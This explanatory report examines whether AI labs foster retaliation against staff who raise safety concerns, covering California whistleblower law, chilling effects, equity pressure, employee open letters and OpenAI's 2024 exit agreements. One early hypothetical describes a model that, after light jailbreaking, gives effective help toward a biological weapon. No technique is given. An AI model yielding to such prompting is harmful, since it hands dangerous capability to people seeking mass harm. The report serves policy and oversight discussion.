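# Retaliation inside AI labs: whether a culture of it can exist and how outsiders could detect it

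## What is a culture of retaliation, and how does it differ from one unfair dismissal?

Retaliation is harm an employer does to a worker for raising a concern. It matters well beyond that worker at an AI lab, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that develops the most capable AI systems. Labs train and test their models in private and decide much of what they publish about the results, so staff are often the first people, and for a while the only people, who know of a danger.

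The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a company whose safety testers find that a model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. Outsiders could in principle find the flaw by testing the product, but the safety testers already know about it, and a government agency may learn of it in time only if one of them is willing to speak.

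Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at 30 whistleblowers, people who had reported wrongdoing by an organisation, in cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% worked for the organisation they reported, which is unsurprising because the cases came from public lists of well-known whistleblowers, and these favour insiders. Half of the 30 made their first report inside the organisation, which suggests that a company often has the chance to answer a concern, or punish the person who raised it, before outsiders hear about it.

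### What counts as harm

Employers can retaliate in less visible ways than dismissal. OSHA's *Know Your Rights*, a guide from the US agency for workplace safety, counts anything that "would dissuade a reasonable employee from raising a concern" as an adverse action. This includes firing, demotion and pay cuts, but also mocking or isolating someone, leaving them out of important meetings, and falsely accusing them of poor performance. The consolidated text of the EU's whistleblower directive (European Union, 2024) adds withheld training, damage to a person's reputation on social media, psychiatric referrals and industry-wide blacklisting. It prohibits threats and attempts as well as completed acts.

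Most of this applies unchanged to an AI lab. A researcher there can also lose a place on a project, access to unreleased models, or company shares that may be worth more than their salary. Blacklisting does more harm in a field with a handful of large employers than in one like accounting.

Smaller injuries are the hardest to take to court. California, where most developers of frontier models have their headquarters, requires more serious harm than OSHA's guide does. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2024), the model jury instruction for these cases, quote a ruling that the harm must materially affect the terms, conditions or privileges of the job. Acts likely only to anger or upset someone do not qualify. If a manager stops inviting a researcher to a weekly meeting because she complained, she has suffered retaliation in the ordinary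 sense, but she could well lose in a California court unless the exclusion damaged her prospects.

### One act, a pattern, a climate

A single act of retaliation has one victim and, often, one manager behind it. A pattern exists when several people who raised concerns suffer the same treatment and comparable colleagues who kept quiet do not. A climate of retaliation exists when staff generally expect harm if they speak up, and so stay silent. "Culture of retaliation" properly refers to this climate, regardless of how many people the company has punished. Its opposite is a speak-up culture, in which staff raise concerns as a normal part of the job and expect an answer.

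An act of retaliation creates a climate through the chilling effect, when colleagues who saw what happened to someone else stay silent. Power Magazine, a trade publication for the electricity industry, reports that the nuclear safety field distinguishes between two terms. A "chilling effect" is a perception that someone is suppressing or discouraging safety concerns. A "chilled work environment" exists once that perception has made a group of employees, or a whole site, less willing to speak. The distinction is useful for AI labs too, because fear can be confined to one team.

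Fear of retaliation can spread through an organisation even if nobody has retaliated. Morrison and Milliken's *Sounds of Silence* describes an employee who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Some colleagues conclude that managers withheld the promotion because of the dissent. The story spreads, and soon people across the organisation believe that management punishes critics, although the promotion may have gone to a better candidate. A belief that speaking up is pointless can silence people just as effectively, and it can spread in the same way after managers ignore a few suggestions.

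Once workers fear retaliation, fewer of them are punished because fewer speak up. Suppose 200 people at one lab raise a concern in a year and managers punish 2% of them, or four people. At a second lab of the same size, only three people dare to raise a concern, and managers punish one. An outsider who counts cases would rate the first lab four times as bad, although a worker who speaks up at the second is more than sixteen times as likely to be punished.

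In 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission investigated a claim that management at a University of Missouri-Columbia research reactor had discriminated against a senior research scientist for raising safety concerns. It also examined an anonymous claim that management had created a chilling effect. The NRC (2001) told the university that the evidence did not substantiate the discrimination claim but did substantiate the chilling effect, as staff were reluctant to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation. In 1994, the agency had cited the reactor for discrimination against two employees who had raised concerns, and management had afterwards taken corrective steps. It is uncertain whether the earlier cases caused the later fear; the agency only questioned how well those steps had lasted.

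One proven act of retaliation also doesn't establish a culture of it. It shows that one employer wronged one worker, but not how colleagues interpreted what happened. An article from the LSE gives two usual causes of fearful silence, abusive superiors and a work climate in which employees fear speaking up. Staff who see a company remove an abusive superior may become more willing to speak up than before, but they will become less willing if it promotes him.

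Some silence at work is also normal. Of the working MBA students whom Morrison and Milliken interviewed, 85% had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. In a survey of 845 line managers that their article cites, only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. Both figures are decades old and neither comes from the AI industry, but they suggest that a lab has a problem if its staff hold back more than people do elsewhere, or hold back about safety in particular.

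Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57–67% of their 30 cases (the range reflects gaps in the records). Their sample consists of famous whistleblowers whose reports succeeded, and it leaves out concerns that a manager quickly fixed. The percentage therefore can't be taken as the likelihood of retaliation for everyone who raises a concern.

### How a court tells retaliation from an ordinary dismissal

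Most private employment in the United States is at will, meaning either side may end it at any time, for a good reason, a bad one or none, unless the law forbids the reason. An unfair dismissal is therefore often lawful. It is usually legal for a manager to fire a researcher for being tiresome, but probably illegal to fire her for reporting a crime.

California's main rule against retaliation is section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, and the leading case on how to prove a breach is the state Supreme Court's decision in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Justice Kruger, 2022). Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's products in Lowe's home improvement stores. By his account, in spring 2017 his supervisor, Clarence Moore, began ordering him to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer had asked for, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would not have to buy it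 back. Lawson told Moore he would not do it and filed two anonymous complaints with the company's ethics hotline. PPG investigated and eventually told Moore to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson and of the evaluations on which Lawson's job depended. Some months later, Moore and his own supervisor recommended dismissing Lawson, and PPG fired him.

The company said the reason was poor performance, and it had evidence. Lawson frequently missed his sales targets, his evaluation scores had dropped sharply after an excellent start, and PPG had put him on a performance improvement plan that spring.

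In a dispute like this, a court first decides whether the worker made a protected disclosure, which is a report that the law protects because of its content and recipient. Section 1102.5, as published by FindLaw, requires the worker to have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a breach of a law or regulation. The report must go to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over the worker, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Testimony to a public inquiry also counts. The Judicial Council's instruction excludes complaints about policies that the worker merely thinks unwise. These rules fit AI badly because a grave danger, such as the one the testers in the bioweapons example know about, may break no law. A newer Californian statute for AI developers partly closes this gap.

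The next element is the employer's knowledge, because a manager who doesn't know that a worker complained cannot have punished her for it. OSHAcademy, a training firm, says an OSHA investigation must establish, among other points, that the employer knew about or suspected the protected activity. California's statute also covers a worker who the employer only believes has reported something or is about to. Anonymity therefore makes punishment less likely, but it also makes the employer's knowledge harder to prove if punishment comes. Lawson avoided this difficulty by refusing Moore directly.

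The worker must then show the harm and its link to the disclosure. If no manager wrote down the motive, the worker has to rely on circumstantial evidence. OSHA's guide gives the example of a worker who told her employer that she had called the agency about a fire hazard. A few days later the employer refused to let her swap a shift, while her colleagues kept swapping theirs. Both the timing and the comparison with her colleagues point to retaliation.

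Many courts used to assess the employer's stated reason with a three-step test from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a 1973 US Supreme Court decision. The worker makes an initial case, the employer offers a legitimate reason, and the worker must then prove that this reason is a pretext, meaning it is not the real one. Lawson lost at the last step. The federal trial judge held that he had too little evidence that PPG's complaints about his performance were a pretext, and dismissed the retaliation claim without a trial.

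On appeal, the federal judges asked California's highest court whether this was the right test, and Kruger answered that it was not. Under a provision that the legislature added in 2003, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the worker has less to prove. He must show that retaliation was more likely than not a contributing factor in the decision, which the Judicial Council of California's instruction defines as any factor that, alone or with others, tends to affect the outcome. Lawson could therefore have a case even if he had been a poor salesman. If the worker shows this, the employer can still win, but only with clear and convincing evidence that legitimate, independent reasons would have led it to the same decision. A draft instruction from the Judicial Council explains that standard to jurors as "highly probable". The Council's *CACI No. 4604. Affirmative Defense* (2013) covers what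 lawyers call mixed-motive cases, in which there is evidence of both a retaliatory and a legitimate reason.

Kruger's opinion settled the test but did not decide whether PPG had retaliated. A worker who can show that the official reason is false still has a strong argument that something else lay behind the decision. But a lab can no longer disprove retaliation just by proving that it had a genuine complaint about a researcher.

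An employer can still dismiss someone who has raised a concern. The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) reminds nuclear plant managers that an adverse action is retaliatory only if they take it at least partly because of the protected activity.

All of this concerns one worker and one decision, so even a clear verdict is weak evidence of the wider workplace climate. Section 1102.5 addresses that climate only in its penalties. When the state's Labor Commissioner sets the civil penalty, which can reach $10,000 per employee for each violation, one factor to weigh is the chilling effect on the exercise of workplace rights.

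### Contracts, shares and what an employer may protect

Contracts can keep people quiet before any retaliation happens. A confidentiality agreement, or nondisclosure agreement, forbids a worker from sharing the company's private information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, which can include criticism based entirely on public facts. The Institute for Law & AI notes that courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms against legitimate whistleblowers, but workers cannot count on that in advance, and the uncertainty discourages them from speaking out.

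Labs commonly pay part of a worker's compensation in company shares or similar units, which vest (become the worker's to keep) in stages. A worker who is fired ordinarily loses the unvested part, so a dismissal shortly before a vesting date can cost them far more than their salary. Workers ought to be able to keep equity that has already vested. OpenAI's exit papers caused an outcry in 2024 because they required departing staff either to promise not to criticise the company or to give up their vested equity.

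Employers have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. At an AI lab, this can include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the methods used to produce them. The Institute for Law & AI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a competitor's weights by hiring one employee with access to them. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help the people most likely to misuse it.

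These are good arguments, and the law largely accepts them. Section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against staff who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. For example, a lab that dismisses an engineer for sending model weights to a friend at a competitor has not retaliated. Since 2016, federal law has made a narrow exception for a worker who passes a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

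Cases are harder to judge when the person who raised a concern also leaked information. Suppose that a researcher warns her manager that a test result puts the company in breach of a regulation, gets no answer, and leaks the result to a newspaper. In the European Union, the directive could protect her if she had first gone to the authorities without result, or if she reasonably believed that the public was in imminent danger. In California, section 1102.5 may protect her warning to her manager, but it does not list newspapers among the recipients of protected disclosures. If the lab fires her and cites the leak, she must show that her warning contributed to the decision. If she does, the lab must show that it would have fired her for the leak alone, which is easiest if it has already dismissed other leakers who had never criticised it.

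## What could let an AI lab punish dissent, and what do its staff report?

Whether managers retaliate against a critic probably depends more on bargaining power than on how a court might later rule on her dismissal. Bargaining power here means how much she can lose and how much the company loses by punishing her, and both losses can be unusually large at an AI lab.

### What a critic can lose

For many researchers, the biggest financial loss in a dismissal would probably be their unvested equity. Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to go public within a year, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Staff at a private company often cannot sell their shares freely, so a researcher who falls out with her manager just before a listing may lose her shares shortly before she could have sold them. A listing also gives executives a new reason to dislike bad news about safety,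 because investors will read it.

Secrecy adds to the lab's power. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies, The Hill reported. Secrecy also weakens a critic's case, because outsiders can't check what she says about an unreleased model and colleagues on other projects may never have seen the test results.

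A company can also search for employees who leak information. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, has collected 22 cases from AI and large technology companies, 16 of which reached the public anonymously through journalists. In one case, from February 2026, OpenAI's security team reportedly used a custom version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, email and documents to work out which employees had seen information that later leaked. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to corroborate them. Companies have good reasons to look for leakers, but an employee who knows of such a tool may hesitate to write a complaint to a colleague, even if she never means to leak it.

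The small number of employers matters most for people whose skills are worth little elsewhere. Someone who has spent five years training frontier models can choose among perhaps half a dozen companies doing the same work at the same scale. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit and expect this to make whistleblowing more socially damaging. A researcher who leaves one lab on bad terms may well find her old manager or his friends working at the next one.

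Foreign staff who lose their jobs may also lose their right to stay in the country. In the United States, someone on an H-1B visa, a common work permit for skilled foreigners, generally has up to 60 days after the job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. A good researcher may find a new job in that time, but the risk to her family's right to stay, as well as to her own income, can discourage her from dissenting even if no manager mentions the visa.

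Commercial pressure to release quickly gives managers a motive to punish dissent. A safety concern often arises shortly before a release, when addressing it means a delay. In another of AIWI's anonymous cases, from April 2025, people inside OpenAI said the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. On that schedule, a tester who asks for one more week looks like an obstacle to her manager, who may leave her out of the next evaluation without thinking of it as punishment.

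Loyalty to a mission is harder to weigh. Some people join a lab because they believe that a careful company should reach powerful AI before a careless one does. They may see public criticism of the lab as help for its competitors, and may shun a critic without any manager asking them to. Among Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers from other industries, social consequences such as a loss of standing among colleagues discouraged at least 14, while worry about damage to the organisation discouraged only two. But all 30 eventually spoke up. The sample excludes people who stayed silent out of loyalty, so it probably understates how strong loyalty is.

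### What restrains the lab

The same researchers are very hard to replace, and a lab that punishes them may lose them to a competitor. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), citing Axios, reports that pay packages for some of the most sought-after researchers are worth hundreds of millions of dollars. These researchers can also get favourable vesting terms and considerable freedom to discuss their work publicly, and some have openly criticised their own employers' decisions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has claimed that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

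A lab that punishes a dissenter may also lose her colleagues. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that AI companies are scared their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep people. Wiblin wants staff to object more loudly, so he has a reason to stress how well objections work. His claim is still plausible for labs that recruited many people through their promises about safety.

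Events at Anthropic in September 2026 fit it fairly well. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned and wrote publicly that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times, which drew on interviews with a dozen employees at several labs, reports that one of his colleagues wrote "It's what we've all been saying" in a group chat. Six of the interviewees said some AI workers were now urging top executives to support a pause in development. An employer that punished one person for holding this view would offend many others who share it. The report also mentions encrypted chats and private dinners alongside the office messaging channels. Staff may have chosen these out of fear, or because people usually prefer to organise in private.

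Retaliation can also bring a lab bad publicity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that OpenAI dropped its threat to departing employees' vested equity in response to media coverage. The law had offered those employees little help.

These restraints protect some people far better than others. Few researchers get nine-figure offers, and a lab can lose a recruiter, a contractor or a junior tester with little trouble. The restraints also work mainly against punishments that other people can see. A dismissal may reach the newspapers, but a smaller share of the computing budget or a lukewarm performance review almost certainly will not. A manager who wanted to punish a critic would therefore probably choose something subtle.

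### A worked example of the cost

A hypothetical example shows how these pressures combine. Suppose a researcher has $2 million in unvested equity and believes she has a 10% chance of being dismissed if she reports a safety problem. Her expected loss is 10% of $2 million, or $200,000. If she is confident that a new employer would replace half of the equity, dismissal would cost her $1 million, and her expected loss would fall to $100,000.

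She then has to compare this with the chance that her report will change anything. Suppose she would pay $1 million to see the problem fixed.

| Her estimate that the report will lead to a fix | What the report is worth to her | No replacement equity (expected loss $200,000) | Half replaced (expected loss $100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | Stays silent | Stays silent |
| 15% | $150,000 | Stays silent | Speaks |
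| 30% | $300,000 | Speaks | Speaks |

The rival offer changes her decision only in the middle row. If she thinks the report is nearly hopeless, she stays silent whatever her prospects elsewhere. Beri and Baker's figures suggest that futility deters people about as often as fear does. Fear of retaliation discouraged between 43% and 83% of their whistleblowers, and doubt that anyone would act on the report discouraged between 40% and 83%, though the records have larger gaps for the second range.

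The example leaves out several things that would make silence more likely. Few people treat a 10% chance of losing $2 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $200,000, especially if the $2 million is most of what they own. Daniel Kokotajlo put about that much vested equity at risk when he left OpenAI, and according to AIWI it was 85% of his family's net worth. The example also leaves out lesser punishments. If the researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that speaking up will stall her career and cost her $300,000, her expected loss rises by $150,000, which is more than the risk of dismissal costs her once she has the rival offer.

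Her 10% is also only a guess, and a chilling effect can raise it. If a colleague raises a concern and loses his job a month later, she might increase her estimate to 20%, which doubles the expected loss from dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues argue that a dismissal which almost nobody can prove to be retaliation sends "its own message to everyone still inside the company". To prevent this, a lab would have to explain such dismissals to its staff, which is difficult without breaching the privacy of the person who left.

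### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The largest public statement by lab employees so far suggests that many of them feel able to speak. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter, had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July. The signers wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that progress.

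The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signers that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. The list had 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Of the signers, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later rose to more than 1,200.

Hundreds of people therefore said publicly, under their own names, that their industry might build something it could not control. This is evidence against the most extreme view, that the labs punish every public expression of worry about AI.

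The letter is much weaker evidence that staff can criticise their own employer, because OpenAI and Anthropic employees who signed it were agreeing with their own leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer. Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that both companies issued supportive statements. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

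The wording also made the letter easy to sign. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* praised the drafters for asking only for the groundwork for a future slowdown and for leaving out the full scale of the danger, so that people who disagreed about the slowdown and the danger could still support it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signers with serious doubts. One of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. Signers did not have to accuse a lab of a specific failure, such as releasing a model that it had not tested properly.

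The signatures from Google and Meta are a little more informative. When Gold's report appeared, Meta had declined to comment and Google had not replied, so the 253 signers at those companies apparently signed without their employer's public endorsement. But senior people at both companies had also signed, which would have reassured the others.

About 24% of the signers at launch withheld their names, even though two of the four main employers supported the letter. In the 2024 letter, whose signers did criticise the companies, six of the 13 were anonymous. The second group is far too small for a firm comparison, and people hide their names for reasons other than fear of their employer, such as avoiding strangers online. Still, the difference is in the direction one would expect if staff feel less safe criticising their own company.

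Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, had all signed the letter under their own names. But so many of their colleagues had also signed it that this does little to explain why OpenAI chose those three.

Another open letter was a slightly harder test, because its signers opposed something their own employers were reportedly considering. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes how hundreds of staff at the two companies called for limits on military uses of AI. The companies were reportedly negotiating to take up an arrangement with the US government that Anthropic had rejected. Even so, the signers directed their anger at officials, whom they accused of trying to divide the companies.

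### What staff say in confidence

People may describe their employer differently when they can do so anonymously. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies for its campaign page *AI Companies*. It reports that a large share of them did not know of, or did not understand, their company's internal whistleblowing system. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, so "a large share" could mean six people out of ten or sixty out of a hundred. It also doesn't say how it found them, and they may have more grievances than the average employee, since people with a concern are the most likely to approach a whistleblowing charity.

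AIWI also publishes two anonymous quotations that it attributes to a survey of insiders. One person admits knowing little about the company's procedures and adds that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". The other expects that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". One would predict this kind of punishment from the restraints on visible retaliation, but one person's expectation doesn't establish that anyone at that company has suffered it.

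Even the origin of these remarks is uncertain. In the forum post *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, AIWI presents the first quotation as something an insider said in an interview. The mix-up may be innocent, since AIWI could have used a questionnaire during its interviews, but it means the interviews and the survey may not be independent evidence.

According to the campaign page, at least one former insider said that managers would automatically learn which of their staff had taken training on the internal whistleblowing process. A lab could easily confirm or deny this. If this is true, employees who are thinking of reporting something would have a strong reason to avoid the training, because taking it could make their managers suspect them. A lab could fix the problem by making the training compulsory for everyone.

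AIWI has since designed a larger survey with Coventry University in England, whose ethics board approved the survey's structure and questions. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The questions cover what concerns staff know of, what stops them from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they could use to raise them. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results as of October 2026.

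The hardest problem for such a survey is verifying that anonymous respondents work at a lab. AIWI plans to distribute the survey through controlled entry points, include trivial questions that only insiders could answer, look for odd patterns in how people complete the form, and remove contradictory responses. AIWI promises respondents that it collects no metadata, but it also says it monitors metadata on how they complete the survey. A security-minded engineer could well notice the contradiction and decide not to respond.

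The results will also have limits that checking cannot remove. Staff with a bad experience have more reason to respond, which would make labs look worse than they are, but the most frightened staff may not respond, which would make labs look better than they are. It is hard to say which effect is larger. AIWI has also said that it will not compare or rank companies. This should reassure staff loyal to their employer, but it means the report is unlikely to reveal whether one lab is worse than another.

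Research on the wider AI workforce suggests that fear only partly explains silence. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) summarises in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority, incentives or organisational support to act on them. An engineer in that position may stay quiet because she thinks nobody would listen, which is the bottom end of the scale in the worked example. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which fear played a more direct part, with AI workers keeping safety concerns to themselves to protect their reputations. Neither finding shows how common such silence is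 at frontier labs.

### Rates from other industries

There is so little data from the labs that one might look elsewhere for a rate of retaliation against whistleblowers. Beri and Baker's figure of 57–67% is the most relevant, since they compiled it to help design a whistleblower office for AI. They drew cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers, and spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each, mostly using interviews and articles from established newspapers. They found retaliation in 17 cases and could not rule it out in three more, which gives the range.

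Between 20% and 30% of the whistleblowers lost their jobs unjustly, 27–37% suffered harassment, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57%, had little or no effect on the careers of 23–40%, and helped those of 17–30%. Someone who speaks up at a lab therefore won't necessarily be ruined, even if her case becomes as famous as these did.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small and skewed towards famous, successful whistleblowers. Even if the 30 had been a random sample, 17 cases of retaliation would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73% (95% confidence interval).

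The selection of cases is a bigger problem, and it biases the sample in both directions. Lists of famous whistleblowers probably include too many people who suffered retaliation, because it makes a better news story. But they also omit anyone whose employer punished them so early that the public never heard of the concern. The workplaces also differ from AI labs. Governments were involved in 43% of the cases, intelligence was the most common industry, and most of the organisations had more than 10,000 employees. An intelligence officer who reports wrongdoing risks prison and has no rival agency competing to hire her.

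Far larger datasets exist, but they tend not to measure retaliation. AIWI cites a 2020 study from George Washington University of nearly two million internal whistleblowing reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. This supports the view that a lab with many internal reports may be healthier than one with few, although well-run companies could have both more reports and fewer violations. The finding doesn't show how often the people who made the reports faced retaliation.

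To calculate a retaliation rate for AI labs, one would need to know how many employees raised a concern in a given period and how many of them were punished for it. None of the six companies that AIWI rates, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publishes the outcomes of its internal reports. AIWI's own collection can't provide a rate either, because AIWI chose its 22 cases from more than 70 based on how strong the public record was, and nobody knows how many other concerns managers settled quietly or ignored. Even a lab's internal files would be incomplete, because managers rarely record that they have stopped inviting a critic to meetings.

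## What did OpenAI's exit agreements hide until 2024?

For years, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise itself. From 2019, anyone who refused risked losing vested equity. OpenAI withdrew these terms in May 2024 and says it never took anyone's vested equity. Outsiders learned of the promise largely because one researcher refused to make it. Until then, they could not tell whether former employees were silent because they had no complaints or because they had agreed not to voice them.

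### What a departing worker had to sign

The threat to equity started with the paperwork that staff signed when they joined. Under its terms, anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose all their units, OpenAI's equivalent of shares, including the vested ones. A general release normally only waives legal claims, so a new employee had little reason to worry about it.

The release that people received on leaving was much broader. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post that the researcher Adam Scholl co-wrote, reproduces its main clauses. The non-disparagement clause prohibited making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. Defamation generally has to be false, but the ban on derogatory statements could also cover accurate ones.

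A confidentiality clause required the signer to keep the terms secret "now and forever". A former employee who had signed therefore couldn't explain why she wasn't commenting on OpenAI. Another clause made her liable, with no upper limit, for all damages the company incurred if she broke her promises.

Another clause barred "interference" with OpenAI's relationships with employees, suppliers and investors, but how much it prohibited is disputed. The post first interpreted it as prohibiting almost anything that might make the company less valuable. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed one of the agreements, argued that it only stopped people from stealing business relationships, and the authors conceded that he might be right.

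In an ordinary severance deal, the company offers extra money in exchange for such promises, but OpenAI offered departing staff the right to keep equity they had already earned. One of four employment law experts Vox consulted, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

OpenAI had two other ways to pressure former staff, according to the documents Vox obtained. It could, at its sole discretion, cut the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero. It could also decide who took part in tender offers, the occasional events where staff of a private company can sell their shares. A former employee shut out of these sales might own units worth millions on paper and be unable to turn them into cash.

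Staff had little time to get advice. In two cases Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, although the underlying terms allowed 60. When one person asked for another week, an OpenAI representative insisted on the deadline. Another asked for two more weeks and got a reminder that not signing "could impact your equity". One former employee declined the first agreement and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him it would exclude him from future tender offers if he didn't sign.

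A court might have refused to enforce much of the agreement. A former employee who later joined METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote under Scholl's post that they had signed it and later received legal advice that it was probably unenforceable. Most people would not want to test that advice in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

### When it began, and how many people signed

The promise of silence is older than the threat to equity. Scholl's post traces the agreements to at least 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit. Someone who worked there at the time commented that the exit agreement didn't threaten equity, because staff had none. Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees in a message leaked to Vox that the equity provision had existed since 2019. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* dates the threat to 2017 too, probably by mistake.

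Estimates of the number of signers are rougher. According to Scholl's post, more than 500 people may have signed. Scholl and coauthors based this figure on an incomplete list of former employees, assuming that most had signed because refusing was so expensive. They later removed several people who said they had never signed, and some employees seem not to have received the agreement at all. The real number could therefore be well below 500, or above it if the list missed many people. It is probably in the hundreds, but only OpenAI could give an exact figure.

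### How the terms came to light

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI after two years spent mostly forecasting the course of AI. He announced his resignation in April 2024 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, writing that he had lost confidence in the company but not mentioning its exit papers. In May, another user, simeon_c, suggested that funders of AI safety work should compensate Kokotajlo for the money he had probably lost by not signing the papers.

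Kokotajlo confirmed in reply that he had taken on no new obligations when he left. He guessed that the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth. He explained that he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI in future, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still limited that freedom.

A few days later Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, resigned along with Jan Leike. The two had led the team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Outsiders wondered why former staff were saying so little about the resignations. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper (2024) explained why in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. She had seen the exit agreement, and reported that it banned criticism for life and that even acknowledging its existence was a breach.

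Other former employees say they never signed, and at least one had resisted with a lawyer's help, so Zvi Mowshowitz overstated it when he said, in a remark AIWI quotes, that everyone had signed until Kokotajlo came along. Kokotajlo was unusual in saying publicly what he had refused and roughly what it cost him. The forum discussion may have prompted Piper's article, as simeon_c later suggested, but AIWI notes that Piper has not confirmed this.

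OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the story's publication, by Piper's later account, and he kept his equity. A spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign. When Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, as her sources thought, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

### Altman's apology and the leaked documents

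On 18 May, Sam Altman apologised on X. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, repeated that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. He called it one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed while running the company.

Vox published a second report, based on leaked documents, on 22 May. A separation letter signed by Kwon told departing staff in plain language that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, for the company that handled OpenAI's equity, and these contained several clawback provisions. OpenAI did not directly answer Vox's question about how the provisions could have been included without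 Altman's knowledge.

The signatures show that Altman had the chance to read the clauses. Chief executives sometimes sign long legal documents without reading them, and if he did so here, his apology could be true. In a court declaration that Fortune (2025) reported, the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov's account deserves some weight because of his time at OpenAI, but he had since moved to a competitor, Anthropic, and filed the declaration in support of a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

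Kwon wrote that OpenAI's team had noticed the provision about a month earlier, and he took responsibility for the delay. So for about a month, some people at the company knew that former staff were under a threat that it now says it never meant to carry out, and apparently nobody told them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May.

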